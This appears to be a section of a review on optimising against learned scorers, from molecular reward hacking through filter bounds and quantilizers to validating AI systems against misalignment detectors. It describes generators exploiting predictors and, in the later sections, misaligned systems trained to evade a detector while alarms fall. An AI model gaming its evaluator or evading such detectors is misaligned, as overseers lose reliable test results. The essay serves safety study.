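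Several groups have tried to keep the search where the predictor is reliable. *PairIT* (2026) describes a generator that modifies a starting molecule to improve a predicted property. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting molecule, the generator collapsed onto molecules whose properties the predictor overestimated, and a quality measure called VIN fell to 0% on one task and 22% on another. With the penalty, the molecules stayed similar to the starting ones and predicted activity stayed high. Rejecting every molecule below a fixed similarity during training worked about as well.

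*A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (2025) uses several predictors and restricts the search to molecules within the reliable region of all of them. If the limits are too strict, these regions may barely overlap, so a second search adjusts the limits to balance reliability against predicted quality. With suitable limits, the generator produced promising molecules, including some known inhibitors of the target.

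A similar problem arises with crystals. *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) based its reward on a learned energy model, which compares each new crystal with known competitors. The policy moved into a narrow family of lithium–oxygen compounds, where there were few known competitors and the energy model gave misleadingly low values. The researchers then withheld the reward wherever known competitors were sparse. They also added a fixed penalty for single-element crystals, which the policy had exploited too.

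The crystal experiments also show how hard it is to keep a test independent. The benchmark judged stability with three energy models, one of which had supplied the reward, and it used the same reference data. Density functional theory (DFT), a slower quantum-mechanical calculation, was the only check that had not been used in any reward. *OLEDLM* (2026), which designs light-emitting molecules, also used DFT. It tested the predictor on 500 held-out molecules before optimisation and then ran separate DFT calculations on the results. Without a penalty for invalid formulas, 11.5% of the generator's outputs were invalid, and some of these received favourable predictions. With the penalty, only 2.6% were invalid, with no loss in the predicted properties.

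*In Search of Beautiful Molecules* (2025) also recommends checking generated molecules with independent methods, because generators can raise a docking score just by adding long carbon chains. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, still lists exploiting the evaluator among the field's open problems.

### The selection bound

A filter has one guarantee that doesn't depend on the quality of its scorer. Suppose that a generator produces bad outputs with probability $b$, and that the filter passes a share $a$ of everything it receives. Outputs that are both bad and accepted can't be more common than bad outputs in general, so

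$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{P(\text{bad and pass})}{P(\text{pass})}\le\frac{b}{a}.$$

Suppose 1 in 1,000 outputs is bad. If a filter passes half of all outputs, at most 0.2% of those it passes can be bad, and if it passes 1%, at most 10% can be. These limits hold even if the scorer gives every bad output the highest possible score. A filter that passes only 1 output in 1,000 has no guarantee, since everything it passes could be bad.

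This bound requires only the base rate and the share that passes, both measured on the generator being filtered. Unlike the chi-squared bound for the robot planner, it doesn't need an estimate of the scorer's errors. The base rate is usually harder to measure, because random tests can easily miss rare failures.

A scorer can also filter repeatedly while the generator stays fixed. Brossard, Frigo and Dehaene (2021), in *Realistic molecule optimization on a learned graph manifold*, remove the last few atoms of a molecule and let a generator trained on realistic molecules complete it again. They accept the new version with probability

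$$\min\big(1,\,e^{(s_{\text{new}}-s_{\text{old}})/T}\big),$$

where $s$ is the score and $T$ a temperature. In the ideal case, after many rounds, a molecule $x$ appears with probability proportional to $P(x)\,e^{s(x)/T}$, where $P$ is the generator's own distribution. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no molecule can become more than $e^{1/T}$ times as common as it was under the generator. This factor is about 7 at $T=0.5$ but 22,000 at $T=0.1$, so a rare bad molecule could become common at low temperatures. Brossard and colleagues report realistic molecules where reinforcement learning produced unrealistic ones.

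### Why training on the score removes the guarantee

Training changes the generator, so the old base rate no longer applies. Suppose a generator initially produces 1 bad output in 1,000, and 1% of its outputs pass. After training on the score, every output passes, but all of them could be bad if the generator has learned to repeat one bad output with a high score. Using the old base rate with the new pass rate in the formula would wrongly imply that at most 0.1% of outputs are bad.

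A KL penalty restores only part of the guarantee. A filter that passes a share $a$ moves the distribution of outputs by a KL divergence of $\log(1/a)$, which is 4.6 for a filter that passes 1%. Now suppose that training has moved a policy by the same 4.6. Its share of bad outputs $q$ has to satisfy

$$q\log\frac{q}{b}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-b}\le4.6.$$

With $b=0.001$, $q$ can be as high as 75%, compared with 10% for the filter. The filter limits how much more common *each* output can become, while the KL divergence limits only an average, so a trained policy can use all of the allowed divergence to make bad outputs more common.

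*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) identifies a further problem when the base policy is a learned imitation of a trusted person. In unfamiliar situations, a cautious imitator has little evidence about what the person would do, so it gives some probability to many simple behaviours. Some of these earn nearly the maximum reward, and a policy can adopt them with only a small KL divergence from the imitator. The paper proves that preventing this requires a fairly tight limit on the divergence, which can be relaxed only extremely slowly as the imitator receives more data.

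Training can also have a guarantee if the scorer's error is at most $\varepsilon$ for *every* policy that training could reach. The top-scoring policy is then at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one, because the scorer can overrate the top-scoring policy by up to $\varepsilon$ and underrate the best by up to $\varepsilon$. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) contrasts such an error bound with an error that is small only on tested examples.

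### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor turned the selection bound into a rule for choosing actions. A *quantilizer* ranks the actions in a base distribution by their score and picks one at random from the top share $q$. The base distribution might be the actions a person would take, weighted by their probability. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the research institute where Taylor worked, states the guarantee in terms of expected cost. Choosing from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of acting from the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% has at most 100 times.

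The proof is short. As Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out, a quantilizer chooses any action $x$ with probability

$$Q(x)\le\frac{D(x)}{q},$$

where $D$ is the base distribution. Multiplying both sides by the cost of each action and adding them up gives the bound on expected cost. The rule does not require anyone to know which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Picking at random is very likely safe, even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple.

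To choose $q$, a designer can weigh the average score of the selected actions against the largest harm that the bound allows. Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the base distribution and are correct, except that 1 action in 1,000 also does 5 points of harm that the score ignores. The average hidden harm is 0.005, so the true value of the quantilizer's choice is on average at least

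$$1-\frac q2-\frac{0.005}{q}.$$

| Share selected from | Average score | Largest expected hidden harm | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no selection) | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.495 |
| 0.1% | 0.9995 | 5 | −4.0 |

Selecting from the top 10% is the best choice. Selecting from the top 1% raises the average score slightly, but its guarantee is no better than that of acting without the score.

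Carey shows that the guarantee depends on the direction of the scorer's errors. The guarantee works well if the score can overrate actions but can't underrate them by much. Otherwise, large unrecorded benefits among the rejected actions could offset large harms among the selected ones and make the average hidden harm in the base distribution look small. If the score can underrate actions without limit but overrate them only by a fixed amount, the best guarantee comes from either copying the base distribution or maximising the score, rather than anything in between. If errors have no limit in either direction, only copying is safe.

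Repeated choices weaken the bound quickly. A quantilizer that makes ten separate choices, each from the top 10%, could make a particular sequence of actions $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the base distribution. MIRI notes that Taylor's quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and depend heavily on the base distribution.

Carey tested approximate quantilizers on three games with faulty scores, using human play as the base distribution. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and a policy trained on this score leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers earned more true reward than policies trained on the faulty score in all three games. However, they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping robot, and only when imitating the top 1% of episodes. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game that met the conditions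 for the guarantee. Carey had 380 recorded pinball episodes, so the top 1% was about four episodes, which is very little data for training a network.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting optimisation in this way would probably not be worthwhile, because it restricts the system's planning everywhere, including where the score is right. In the example above, selecting from the top 10% reduced the average score by only 0.05 points. The reduction would be much larger if good outputs were very rare in the base distribution, as high-scoring molecules that could be synthesised were in some of Gao and Coley's tasks.

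### Validating against a detector

The same distinction matters when developers train AI systems and test them for misalignment, meaning a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025), Matt MacDermott argues that developers should save the misalignment test for the end of training and discard any system that fails.

MacDermott imagines a list of training methods, 90% of which produce a misaligned system. A test passes 90% of aligned systems and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If developers try methods at random until a system passes, that system has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they instead train systems with a penalty for failing the test, MacDermott expects the chance to stay near 10%, because a small change to a misaligned system is enough to make it pass.

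Suppose Alice wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker. She asks passers-by to translate a sentence, and the first to succeed does speak French. Bob instead advertises the same test and prize on a poster. The first person to see it looks up the translation, so Bob learns nothing about whether they speak French.

Consider a less extreme case, in which 20% of training runs produce a bad system. The detector flags 80% of the bad runs and 10% of the good ones. Of every 100 runs, 4 bad and 72 good ones pass, so the share of bad runs among those that pass is

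$$\frac{0.2\times0.2}{0.2\times0.2+0.8\times0.9}=\frac{0.04}{0.76}\approx5.3\%.$$

The selection bound alone would allow $0.2/0.76$, or 26%. The detector's accuracy accounts for the difference.

Training against the detector could lower the 80%. If bad systems learn to evade the detector until it flags only 10% of them, the same rate as for good systems, then 20% of the runs that pass are bad and the test is useless. The developers would see fewer alarms and might think training had worked.

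Training could also turn some bad systems into good ones, which would lower the base rate. If training continues until every run passes, the 4 bad runs that the detector missed remain bad. To match the filter's 5.3%, training would have to fix about 92% of the 16 runs the detector flagged, rather than teach them to hide. The penalties tested on language models reduced hacking on independent measures, so MacDermott's assumption that training fixes almost nothing is probably too pessimistic for some detectors. But developers can't use the same detector to find out how many systems training fixed.

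### Retries and weak filters

If every run is independent, the first run to pass has a 5.3% chance of being bad, whether it was the first attempt or the fiftieth. But runs from the same team are often not independent, because they share data, code and ideas. A commenter on MacDermott's post made a similar objection, that alignment may be easy enough for many ideas to work or so hard that almost none do.

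Suppose, in the extreme case, that 20% of teams have a method that always produces bad systems, and the other 80% have one that always produces good ones. Each team retrains until a run passes or it reaches a limit. A bad method then passes within $n$ attempts with probability $1-0.8^n$.

| Attempts allowed | Bad share of passing systems, independent runs | Bad share of passing systems, same method each time |
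|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 10.9% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 14.4% |
| 10 | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| No limit | 5.3% | 20% |

The last column also applies to a team that keeps testing the same system with a detector whose errors vary randomly from test to test. Developers can limit the damage by setting the number of attempts in advance and changing the method after a failure. But if they use the detector's results to choose each change, they are searching against it, though much more slowly than training would. MacDermott acknowledges that real validation involves some of this search but argues that it causes far less overfitting than training does.

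A filter can also work as intended and still achieve too little. MacDermott calculates that if 1% of systems are good and good systems are twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a passing system has about a 2% chance of being good. In the example with 20% bad runs, one detector lowers that share to 5.3%, which may be far too high for a dangerous system.

Adding detectors helps if their errors are independent. Each detector multiplies the odds that a passing system is bad by $0.2/0.9$, so the share of passing systems that are bad falls to 1.2% with two detectors, 0.27% with three and 0.06% with four. About 52% of runs would still pass all four. The calculation fails if one kind of bad system gets past every detector, as the strange ALDH1 molecules got past all three of Langevin and colleagues' predictors.
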